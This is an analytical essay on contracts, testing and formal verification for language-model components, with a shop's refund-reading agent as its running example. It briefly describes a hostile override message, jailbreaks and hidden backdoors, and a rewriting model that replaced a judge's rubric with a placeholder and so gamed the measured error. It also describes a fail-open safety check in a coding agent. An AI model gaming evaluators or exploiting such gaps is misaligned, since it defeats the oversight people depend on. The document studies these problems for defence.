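Another experiment compared contracts with and without the recovery mechanism. For each of the four models tested, the average number of soft violations was the same to two decimal places in both conditions. The composite reliability score fell by about 0.2 without recovery, but the score partly measures recovery. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that recovery reduced violations.

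The effects on hard clauses are smaller but more believable, because the evaluator found violations in both groups. The rules raised Mistral Large 3's hard compliance from 83.8% to 88.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 91.4% to 94.6%. The other five models showed no significant difference.

Compliance also depended on what users wrote. In another experiment, Bhardwaj inserted a hostile message at the third turn. Mistral Large 3 kept all its hard clauses when the message was a crude attempt to override its instructions, but only 91.1% of them when the message probed the limits of the rules. Any average over these sessions depends on how many messages of each kind the tester includes.

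### The cost of evidence

If a component succeeds with probability p on each independent run, it succeeds on n runs in a row with probability pⁿ. To support a claim of at least p with 95% confidence, the shop therefore needs enough failure-free runs to make pⁿ at most 0.05:

| Claimed probability | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

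The confidence level describes the test, not the component. If the component's true success rate were below 99.9%, it would complete 2,995 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. One failure raises the number of runs needed to support 99.9% at the same confidence level to about 4,700.

For G6, an employee has to decide which order the customer meant in each run. At two minutes per email, 2,995 emails take about 100 hours. If the shop labels only 1,000 emails and the reader gets ten wrong, the shop can claim a success rate of at least about 98.3%. The full clause would then be: "With this model version and prompt, on emails like those of last spring, the reader records the right order with probability at least 0.983 (95% confidence)."

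*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a certificate as covering only the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents used in the test.

The calculation assumes independent runs from a single distribution. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that agents satisfy this, partly because identical instructions can lead to different plans. But runs can vary and still be independent, as throws of a die are. The steps within a session do depend on each other, so the shop should count whole sessions as runs. Repeated tasks are a problem too. GPT-5.2 broke no hard clause in its 30 sessions with the contract, which would support a p of about 0.90 if the sessions were independent draws. But they were three runs each of ten tasks, so they support a lower p for financial advice in general.

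Sequential testing can reduce the number of sessions needed, because the tester checks the evidence after every session and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose the shop wants to know whether an agent succeeds in at least 95% of sessions or at most 85%, and accepts a 5% risk of error either way. The standard test adds 0.11 to a running total after each success and subtracts 1.10 after each failure, so one failure cancels about ten successes. The agent passes when the total reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. An agent that never fails passes after 27 sessions.

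Bhardwaj and colleagues give the expected length of this test as roughly 58 sessions, compared with 184 for a fixed sample. But the 184 sessions are for a different task, estimating a success rate to within 10 percentage points. A fixed sample would need about 90 sessions to decide between success rates of 85% and 95%, so the test saves about a third.

The team must also choose its stopping rule in advance. If it watches the results and stops when they look good, it will approve too many bad agents. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a different sequential certificate that stays valid no matter when the team stops.

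### Three layers for a care robot

Bensalem and colleagues propose a chain of three probabilistic contracts, in which each guarantee supplies the next assumption. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot controlled by a language model to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00. It should check whether the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The model writes a plan, which then passes through three layers:

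| Layer | When it checks | Assumption | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | An authorised person made the request | The plan follows the request, the facility's rules and ethical limits | Rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours |
| Operational | After the sensors report, before and during the task | The user layer's guarantee | The robot acts only in conditions for which it has certification | Blocks Room 15 during a clinical procedure and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor |
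| Functional | Continuously while the robot moves | The operational layer's guarantee | No collisions or excessive force, and a correction or safe stop after any violation | Stops when a resident steps into the corridor |

Lower layers also report to higher ones. When rearranged furniture blocks the delivery point in Room 18, the functional layer sends an updated map to the operational layer, and the user layer can then produce a new plan.

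The operational layer always gives the same verdict for the same estimate of the robot's surroundings. It still needs a probability, because its verdict may be wrong in some of the situations the robot meets. The probabilities in this design are therefore guarantees about the average over those situations.

The paper contains no experiment, and its numbers are illustrative. It gives the three layers success probabilities of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, each conditional on success in the layers before it, for an overall probability of 0.857. The first figure draws on tests of other safety tools, and the other two assume that the earlier layers filter out difficult cases. A second calculation, also described as exact, gives 0.826 for the same robot. The two calculations cannot both be right, because they assume different rates at which layers fail together.

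Bensalem and colleagues also argue that fewer than three layers can never be enough, because each kind of safety depends on information that becomes available at a different time. A rule about rest hours can be applied to the plan at once, but whether Room 15 is free depends on the sensors, and a collision depends on how the robot and the residents move. They conclude that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages must either leave one kind of safety unchecked or "implicitly reconstruct the three-stage structure" inside one component.

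That last clause greatly weakens the claim. Suppose a single program checks the plan, checks each room before the robot enters it, and then monitors the robot's movements. It does everything the three layers do, and Bensalem and colleagues would count it as three layers with hidden boundaries. They have a good practical reason to prefer visible boundaries, because an inspector can then test each stage separately, but this does not show that a single component must be unsafe.

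The proof also requires somebody to approve the plan before the robot observes anything, on the grounds that physical actions are hard to reverse. But a robot can read its sensors while standing still. One check just before it moves could cover both the facility's rules and the state of the rooms, provided the robot repeats the check when conditions change. A second check would then control its movements. Only the requirement that approval come before observation excludes this two-stage design from the proof.

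The refund reader does not move, so it does not need the functional layer. Looking up an order is harmless, and the payment is the first step that is hard to reverse. A single check just before the payment can apply both the refund limit and the rule about earlier look-ups, because by then the wrapper has the information that both need.

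## The view that the guarantee should be proved of the model itself

An amount can pass that check and still be wrong, and tests cover only emails like the ones in the sample. Supporters of a third approach want to prove the guarantee from the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Such a proof would cover every email that the assumption allows, including fraudulent emails that no one has written yet.

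A proof is possible in principle despite random sampling, because the network computes the token probabilities with fixed arithmetic. Such a proof could establish the per-input guarantee, s(x) ≥ 0.99 for every email x in A, which tests cannot establish.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed testing. Someone who tampers with a model can also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect. Testers would almost never trigger it by chance, but a proof over all inputs would have to rule it out.

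### How a proof about a network works

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function, which in many networks replaces negative numbers with zero. To prove a property, a verifier starts with a region of inputs and a condition on the output, then calculates, layer by layer, how large or small each neuron's value can be for inputs in that region.

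Suppose a tiny network decides whether to pass an email to an employee. Its inputs a and b are scores between 0 and 1 for how angry and how confusing the email is. It has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and an output y:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

y = h₁ − h₂

The email goes to an employee if y is greater than 0. The shop wants to prove that this happens whenever both scores are at least 0.2.

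The simplest method tracks only the range of each value. In this region, a + b lies between 0.4 and 2, so h₁ does too. Since a − b lies between −0.8 and 0.8, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.8. The output is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is too low to prove the property. This bound is lower than necessary, because h₁ is 0.4 only when a and b are both 0.2, and h₂ is then 0.

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. In this region, h₂ never rises above the straight line 0.5(a − b) + 0.4. This gives:

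y ≥ (a + b) − 0.5(a − b) − 0.4 = 0.5a + 1.5b − 0.4

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0, when a and b are both 0.2. The shop needs y to be greater than 0, so this narrowly fails.

The verifier can finish the proof by splitting the region in two. If a ≥ b, then h₂ = a − b and y = 2b, which is at least 0.4. If a < b, then h₂ = 0 and y = a + b, which is also at least 0.4. The property therefore holds for every pair of scores in the region, although the verifier has not run the network on any of them.

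Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 undecided neurons could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers use straight-line bounds and split only where those bounds are too loose.

### What verifiers can handle

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 verifiers performed on 3,618 problems. A verifier earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. Four sets of problems show its range:

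| Network | Weights | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones | 13,000 | The network gives suitable advice on turning | 139 proved and 47 refuted, out of 186 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | The label stays the same when selected pixels change slightly | 18 proved, out of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel value changes by at most 1/255 | 123 proved, out of 200 |
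| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's variants gets the right label | 418 proved and 662 refuted, out of 1,080 |

The number of weights in a model is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition's vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than the image classifier, but they contain more kinds of operation that a straight line fits badly. They have only two or three layers, although the competition's designers had removed the easiest problems from that set. Language models are also transformers, and are far larger.

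Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. The designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so this set would rarely expose a verifier that wrongly answered "proved". ACT lost points elsewhere for ten wrong or unsupported answers. Even the winner gave one such answer, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. They also warn that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the answer in very close cases.

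The sentence classifiers are the most similar to the refund reader. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list, for example to recognise users who ask whether they are talking to a robot. The designers generated variants of each sentence, such as versions with typing errors, and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists. A proof covers every point in that box but not the language model that produced the numbers. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

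For the refund reader, the region would have to contain every email of up to 2,000 words that meets the assumptions. The reader also writes its record one token at a time, so the network runs again after each token, with its earlier choices as part of the input. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that work on verifying transformers has focused on robustness to hostile changes in the input. It calls adapting methods for rare events to language models an open challenge, and tries to meet it. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests another approach, matching types of transformer with simpler mathematical machines whose abilities theorists already understand.

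### Working backwards from the rest of the system

Contracts for learned components are most developed in research on cars and aircraft. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) started with the network. They grouped inputs to a collision-avoidance system for drones into clusters with the same correct advice, then tried to prove that the network gave that advice throughout the region around each cluster. They proved this for 125 regions, and for another 52 they ruled out only particular wrong answers.

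Each region gives a small contract. Its assumption is that the input lies in the region, and its guarantee is the correct answer. In another example, a car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The braking system guarantees this if the network reports a red light, and the network guarantees the correct report for images in its proved regions. For any other image, a monitor must trigger a safe response.

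Five years later, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, reversed the order by analysing the rest of the system first and then calculating what it needed from the network. Their example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway. A 24-layer network estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line from a camera image. A controller then chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

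Let M be the controller and the plane's movements, and P the safety property. The weakest assumption A_w is the one that satisfies the following condition for every possible network and camera N:

N meets A_w if and only if M and N together meet P

To find it, a program lets the network report anything and identifies every sequence of reports that could lead to a violation. For each one, it then works backwards to the last report that could have prevented the violation and forbids the bad choices at that point.

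In the simplest version, the network reports one of three positions and one of three angles, so there are nine possible reports. Suppose the plane is far to the right of the centre line and pointing further right, so that only a left turn is safe. The assumption allows three of the nine reports, because all three make the controller turn left. One of these wrongly puts the plane in the centre, and another wrongly has it pointing straight ahead. The network only has to be accurate enough for the controller to turn safely.

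The resulting assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and plane. With 303 possible reports, the assumption has 301 states, and the program computed it in 82 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues considered it infeasible to prove that the camera and network meet the assumption, partly because nobody can model every change in the light. They instead proposed using the assumption as a monitor that stops the system when the reports break it.

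The system doesn't know the plane's true position, so the monitor compares the reports with where the plane should be. The commands since the start determine that position, because each command has exactly one effect in the model of the plane's movements. The guarantee therefore depends on that model. If a gust of wind pushed the plane sideways, the monitor could allow an unsafe turn.

The estimate of how often the monitor would intervene comes from the network's measured errors on 11,108 images. One version of the network judged the plane's position correctly 96% of the time when it was near the centre line, but only 32% when it was far to the left. The probability of a stop approached 1 as the journey got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. In the model, the monitor keeps the plane safe with either network, and better accuracy only reduces the number of stops.

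Related work calculates the risk without a monitor. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and network with a table of measured error rates. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) describes separate tables for different conditions and a rule that bounds the probability of error however the conditions vary.

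Working backwards lets engineers derive a requirement for the network without analyzing its weights. The requirement stays the same when they retrain or replace the network, and it allows errors that do no harm.

For the refund reader, the rule that no customer gets back more than the order cost would lead to the limit in G4, which the wrapper already enforces. To derive a requirement for G7, the shop would need a model that includes the amount each customer is due, just as the taxiway model includes the plane's true position. The model would also have to cover what happens after a mistake, such as whether an underpaid customer complains and an employee corrects the refund. The shop might then find that it can tolerate small errors but not large ones. A monitor could not enforce a requirement that rules out large errors, because the correct amount is unknown when the payment goes out, so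 the shop would have to estimate how often the reader meets it.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Verifiers normally have a network's weights but no explanation of why it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such an explanation to shorten the proof. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and 8,320 weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

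The researchers worked out how the models solved the task. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each part of the input influences the answer. These models gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copied whatever received the most attention. The researchers used this explanation to construct shorter proofs of a minimum accuracy:

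| Proof | Proved accuracy, on average | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also simplify the attention and copying calculations | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof is valid because if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The third proof saves more work by treating some parts of the calculation separately and assuming the worst case for how they combine. Some of the other short proofs gave lower bounds on accuracy of less than 0.001%.

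These guarantees are for average accuracy, with every sequence equally likely. A test on 10,000 random sequences would probably support an accuracy of at least 99.8% with 95% confidence. For this task, the shortest proof in the table gives a bound that is certain but much further from the true accuracy, at 70.2%.

Gross and colleagues attribute much of the loss to small irregularities in the weights that their explanation does not cover. In practice these largely cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination unless it rules that combination out. The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up across layers.

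*BlockCert* (2025) runs into a similar problem with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. It treats the model as a series of blocks and uses a theorem, checked in Lean, to combine the errors in the descriptions of the blocks. If each block could double the errors it received, an error could grow about a millionfold over twenty blocks. The bounds on each block's error also come partly from measurements on selected prompts. *BlockCert* therefore claims no formal guarantee for all inputs.

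### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader programme called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how far the AI system satisfies the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a proof that violations never happen or a reliable upper limit on their probability.

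The verifier can check the network's output instead of examining the network itself, for example by proving that a language model's Rust translation of a C program does the same thing as the original. This version of the programme is close to the Airlock, which requires a proof before each action. It avoids the problem of enormous networks, but it works only if someone can state what a correct output is.

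Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need very accurate data about the starting conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology, where scientists don't yet know what much of our RNA does. It supports verified software but argues that this can't replace other work on AI safety, partly because developers who used only verified tools could not compete with those who built generally capable AI.

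Dalrymple and colleagues had answered some of these points in advance. They argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes those assumptions explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If a proof covers n steps and the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, the system should meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For human behaviour, the model can list many possible responses, and the proof must then hold for all of them.

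These replies defend the method better than they defend its usefulness in complicated settings. The guaranteed probability shrinks with every step, as does an agent's chance of getting through a long session. A model that allows for every possible human response may also make it impossible to prove anything useful. But the objections about physics and biology hardly affect the refund system, because its orders and payments are records in a database.

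### When AI systems write the proofs

Formal verification used to require so much expert labour that few projects could undertake it. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to do most of this work, and AI systems now write long proofs that computers can check. They also build verification tools. Two researchers used the coding agent Claude Code for two months to build Vibecheck, which finished a close second in the 2026 competition.

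People can rely on a long proof without understanding it. A proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code, and it will reject an invalid step no matter who wrote it. The shop would only have to trust the checker and confirm that the theorem expresses the intended guarantee.

This removes much of the labour, but the theorem must still be true and have a proof of manageable length. The model gives even forbidden records a tiny probability, so a prover could only establish an upper limit on that probability, and irregularities in the weights could make every proof of that length too weak.

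One way to avoid proving the guarantee about the weights is to replace the network with a program. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic method turned what it had learned into Python code, and the researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition has a short algorithm and an exact definition, and nobody has a comparably short program for a task such as understanding customers' emails.

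Even with a better prover, the shop would also need a formal statement of what a text should mean. It can already write G1 to G5 as formulas, but the wrapper enforces those without any proof about the network. A proof about the weights would be most valuable for G6 and G7, but the shop could not begin one without a formula for which order a customer means and how much the customer is due.

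## The objection that what matters cannot be written as a checkable condition

A sceptic would reply that the formula is missing because nobody could write it. If the shop had a rule for finding the right order and amount in any email, it could use an ordinary program instead of a language model. A checkable clause is also a rule, so on this view the clauses that code can check will cover only the easy parts of the task, which matter least.

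The refund reader's contract seems to confirm the objection, because code can enforce every guarantee except G6 and G7, the only two that concern whether the customer gets the right refund.

### Tasks without a written rule

In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) make this argument about machine learning in general. Their main example is a system that writes captions for photographs. They write that its developers use machine learning "exactly because we do not have a specification in the first place". People rate the captions, and different people may prefer different ones.

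The system captions photographs using three learned components. The first lists objects that may be in the photograph, the second writes 500 possible sentences with those words, and the third picks the sentence that best fits the picture. For one photograph, it produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The first component had reported a blender that was not there, the second had written an implausible sentence, and the third had chosen it. Without contracts, there is no clear way to say which component was at fault. Improving a component can also make the result worse. When researchers corrected the list of objects for another photograph, the new caption included a person who was not in the picture.

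Safety engineers had already met this problem in cars, where the ISO 26262 standard assumes that every component has a complete specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that a set of training examples cannot replace that specification because it is always incomplete. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a specification in formal logic instead. A formula could describe a pedestrian by legs, arms, a torso and a head, but somebody would then have to define a leg in terms of pixels, which are all the camera supplies. The shop has the same difficulty with a policy such as "refund damaged items in full", because a program would need a definition of "damaged" that it could apply to an email.

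People may not know their own criteria in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a study in which nine people graded a model's attempts to extract names from tweets, and a tool turned their criteria into automatic checks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some to find out what their criteria were. Two of them at first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most entries were proper nouns.

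Two other people agreed on a rule against hashtags but meant different things by it. One wanted the model to leave out "Nike" if the tweet said "#Nike", and the other wanted it to keep the name and drop the symbol. The tool gave both the same code check, which matched only one person's grades. Such changes and disagreements affect measured contracts too. If an employee's idea of a fair refund shifts while labelling a thousand emails, the success rate is not measured against a single standard.

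### A judge that needs its own contract

The shop could have a second model read each email and decide whether the refund record is right. But this judge is also a language-model component. Its guarantee would be that it approves a record only if the order and amount are correct, so checking the judge is as hard as checking G6 and G7. A third model could judge the second, but however many models the shop adds, either a person has to check the last one or the shop has to trust it without further evidence.

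Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that a second model does not provide independent evidence, because its errors arise in the same way as the first model's. Yin would end the chain of models checking models only with something like a known correct answer, a physical measurement or the result of running a program.

Shared errors make the judge approve many more wrong records. Suppose the reader gets 2% of records wrong and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 2% of records. The judge approves a wrong record for one email in 2,500 if these errors are unrelated, but for one in 100 if it also errs on half of the emails the reader gets wrong. Yin's rule seems too strict, since a judge that catches half the errors is still useful. But the shop can't find out how many errors the judge catches without having people check some of the records.

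Recent tests give reason to be cautious about automatic judges. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compared how well seven automatic validators and human judges found doubtful items in two sets of grammar questions. No validator did better than a single human judge, and on one of the sets six of the seven did worse. In that set, a panel of three models found 11% of the doubtful items, while one person found 47%, though the panel also raised fewer false alarms.

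A judge could agree with people on most items without considering what the answers mean. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that methods which read only the surface form of answers reproduced 55–67% of the labels in five public collections. They propose that a verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and should change after a small edit that alters that quality. For the refund judge, making the email more polite should not affect the verdict, but changing "arrived broken" to "arrived" should.

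The information a judge receives may matter more than its ability. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges with and without the source material for the text they were judging. In one test, the most capable judge scored 0.217 without the source, while a mid-range judge scored 0.336 with it. The refund judge would therefore need to see the email, the order and the policy, but the email may contain the same trick that misled the reader.

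### Limiting what a judge can do

*Sapien* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing rules on agents, offers a partial answer to the regress. If a user asks an agent to summarise a document and send the summary to Alice, ordinary code can ensure that the agent reads only that document and sends one email to Alice. A model then judges only whether the summary is faithful. It sees just the document and the proposed email, and its approval cannot permit anything the code forbids.

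Let W again be the set of traces that the code lets through, and J the set that the judge would approve. The system allows only W ∩ J, which is a subset of W. If W satisfies the refund limit, so does W ∩ J, even if an attacker controls every verdict. The judge can still approve a wrong refund below the limit or block a correct one. The regress therefore affects only the clauses about meaning, not those that code enforces.

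Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reached a similar design after running systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions. In an early version, the rewriting model replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without scores, and the surrounding program recorded every score as 3 out of 5. This happened to be closer to the average human score than the judge's real scores were, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

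In Wahi's later design, a model still grades each proposed change, but the system rejects any change that fails a mechanical check, even if the model approved it. The system logged 13 automatic rejections and reversals. In six of them, the grader had approved a change that then made the measured results worse, in one case reducing a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi acknowledges that the grader has the same weaknesses as any other model judge. Engineers provided the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 code directories in one test set, and a model adjusted to match the engineers provided the other 39.

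Most developers end the regress with human review. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of deployed agents. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on human checks, 52% on model judges and 42% on rules. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, and every team that used a model judge combined it with human review. Some teams sent answers with low confidence scores to experts and checked a random sample of the rest.

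Such a sample can make an imperfect judge useful. Suppose employees label enough records to establish that the judge rejects 80% of wrong records and 2% of correct ones. If it rejects 5% of all records in a month, the share w of wrong records satisfies:

0.05 = 0.80w + 0.02(1 − w)

This gives a w of about 3.8%. The employees have not read most of that month's emails, but their labels support the estimate as long as the judge's error rates have not changed.

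Checking ordinary code also depends on human judgment, because somebody has to decide what the program should do. The shop can decide this once for the payment component and write it as a formula, but employees have to keep judging individual cases for G7.

### Ambiguity that can be removed

In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) accept much of the sceptic's diagnosis but expect progress. They trace the difficulty of building reliable systems from language models to the ambiguity of natural language. Without an exact statement of what a component should do, nobody can tell whether it has done it or how it will work with other components. But they argue that in many cases the ambiguity exists only because precise instructions are hard to write.

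They distinguish a statement specification, which describes what a task should achieve, from a solution specification, which tells the user how to check the result. A task can have one without the other:

| Task | Is the task clear? | Can the user check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve x³ − x = 0 | Yes | Yes, by putting the answer back into the equation |
| Name the longest river in the world | Yes | Not from the question alone |
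| Say how long it takes to go from Venice to Paris | No, but the user can add which cities and what transport | Not from the question alone |
| Write a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style | No, and there is no clear way to make it so | No |

The equation shows a weak step in the sceptic's argument, because someone who cannot write a rule for finding an answer may still be able to write one for checking it. A check can also rule out some wrong answers without identifying the right one. Stoica and colleagues cite a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a recent model for $1. Nobody could write rules for a whole sales conversation, but enforcing a minimum price would have prevented that offer. Checkable clauses may cover only a small part of the task, but that part can be important.

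Stoica and colleagues also suggest ways to find and remove ambiguity. A program can ask the model the same question several times and show the user where the answers differ, or the model can state the assumptions behind its answer. If the refund reader gives €80 on some runs and €27 on others for a lamp that sometimes flickers, the shop's policy may have no rule for goods that partly work. If the manager adds one, employees will agree more often about the correct refund, which makes G7 easier to measure. But a person or a model still has to understand from the email that the lamp flickers.

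Attempts to turn written rules into checks suggest that this works for some rules but not all. In tests, the *NOMOS* compiler found possible rules in six of the eight sections of an airline's policy and eight of the twelve sections of a retailer's. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that learns rules from users' corrections to coding agents and sorts the rules into three groups. Code checks rules such as a word limit, a model checks rules that need interpretation, and rules with no reliable check remain in the agent's instructions as guidance. The system activates a check only if it gives the expected verdict on every test case. This sorting identifies the rules that depend entirely on the agent's model.

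Kästner and colleagues similarly soften their own argument by acknowledging that ordinary software rarely has complete specifications either, and that programmers often work with informal descriptions that leave out important behaviour. The difference is that programmers can usually write a more precise specification when they need one.

### What 496 call sites should have checked

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* provides the best field evidence on this dispute. The study examined 496 call sites, the places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply, in 40 popular open-source agent systems. To judge whether the checks at these sites were adequate, the researchers had to know which checks were missing. They could not reliably learn this by reading the code, because a missing check does not appear there, and someone who reads the code first may overlook the same things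 as its developers.

The researchers therefore divided the work among four language-model agents, each with access to different information:

1. One agent read the call site in its surroundings and described what the call had to achieve. Every statement had to remain true if developers replaced the current prompt, format and checks.
2. Another agent saw only this description and derived the expected contract. It could include a clause only if a failure was possible without it, no legitimate answer would break it, and the other clauses did not already imply it.
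3. A separate agent saw only the code and listed the clauses that the program implemented.
4. The last agent compared the two contracts and decided whether the program met each expected clause.

The refund reader might be described as a component that turns a customer's complaint into a refund request. An agent that saw only this description could derive the clause that the amount must not exceed what remains refundable. If the code checked only that the amount was positive, comparing it with this clause would reveal the missing upper limit.

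The study thus used models to judge programs and people to check the models' judgements. Three authors made 17,428 judgements, with two reviewing independently and the third settling their 604 disagreements. The reviewers could not see the code either when they reviewed the descriptions and expected contracts. Their agreement on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.95 for the expected contracts and 0.96 for the final verdicts.

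When reviewers approve nearly everything, AC1 can be high even if they never agree on a fault. If two reviewers each reject three items out of 100, with no overlap, their AC1 is 0.94, while Cohen's kappa, an older statistic, is −0.03. In the study, kappa was 0.96 for the verdicts, but only 0.60 for the expected contracts and 0.33 for whether a description was free of details from the code. The reviewers therefore agreed strongly about whether programs met the expected clauses, but less about which descriptions and clauses were faulty.

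The expected contracts are reconstructions, and other analysts might have chosen somewhat different clauses. Some descriptions may also include details from the code by mistake. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, but excluding them changed the share of unmet clauses by less than one percentage point.

### Many checks, few complete contracts

The checks matter because programs often act on a model's output directly. Of the 917 outputs in the study, 48% either influenced what the program did next or ran as code. Nearly three quarters of these never reached a person.

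At 82% of call sites, code checked something both before and after the call. But the programs failed to meet 63% of the expected clauses, and only 5.3% of the sites met their whole contract. The median site met a third of its clauses.

The 5.3% figure adds less than it seems to. If a site needs four clauses and meets each with probability 0.37, independently of the others, it meets all four only about 2% of the time. The 63% figure is a better measure of how much is missing. In most of these gaps, the program checked the right property, but only for some values or in some situations.

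Ten patterns account for 1,685 of the 1,697 gaps. The last column counts the gaps whose missing clause also mattered for security:

| Pattern | What the program fails to do | Gaps | Relevant to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked inputs | Check the inputs before calling the model | 330 | 3 |
| Unchecked content | Check that the answer has a proper basis | 253 | 20 |
| Partial format check | Check the whole format of the answer | 249 | 11 |
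| Underspecified prompt | Tell the model everything the task requires | 242 | 8 |
| Fail-open handling | Reject an invalid answer instead of continuing | 146 | 1 |
| Unvalidated action | Check that the proposed action was on offer | 138 | 23 |
| Path-dependent check | Apply a check on every route through the program | 101 | 23 |
| Faulty request | Keep outside text intact and separate from instructions | 93 | 12 |
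| Too much authority | Give the model only the tools it needs | 90 | 10 |
| Prompt-only check | Test in code what the prompt requests | 43 | 2 |

The pattern closest to the sceptic's concern is unchecked content, which accounts for 15% of the gaps. But a program could catch some of these gaps without understanding meaning. For example, one system kept a model's summary even if it was empty.

An optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, illustrates fail-open handling. Before a tool runs, a model compares the proposed call with a security policy and chooses whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. If the model's reply is empty or cannot be parsed, or if the request fails, the program approves the call. Five of the check's six possible outcomes lead to approval. Two later safeguards would stop the call if they received an error, but the check has already turned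 every error into an approval. A better model would not solve this problem, because the fault is in the ordinary code that handles the model's answer.

### From 1,697 gaps to 114

Most of the gaps had no consequences for security. The researchers excluded 1,407 of them:

- 716 arose before the model had replied.
- In 303 cases, another check stopped the bad value or limited it to a safe range.
- 137 concerned values that never reached any part of the program relevant to security.
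- 84 needed unusual settings or lay in code that never ran.
- The other 167 fell under the remaining exclusion rules, such as one for gaps that could only cause a crash or a poorer answer.

That left 290 gaps at places where a bad output could have a harmful effect. In 176 of these, the missing clause was unrelated to the harm. For instance, a program might fail to reject empty replies when the danger came from replies with the wrong content. In the other 114, enforcing the missing clause would have prevented the harm or left fewer ways to cause it.

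The 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults. The researchers triggered 38 of the faults, 36 of them with output from a real model, and wrote a code fix of between 1 and 366 lines for each of the 38. Every fix stopped the original failure, and 23 closed every route to it that the researchers knew of. The other 15 were partial, some because the program would have needed to judge meaning and others because it needed stronger isolation or infrastructure that a small change could not add.

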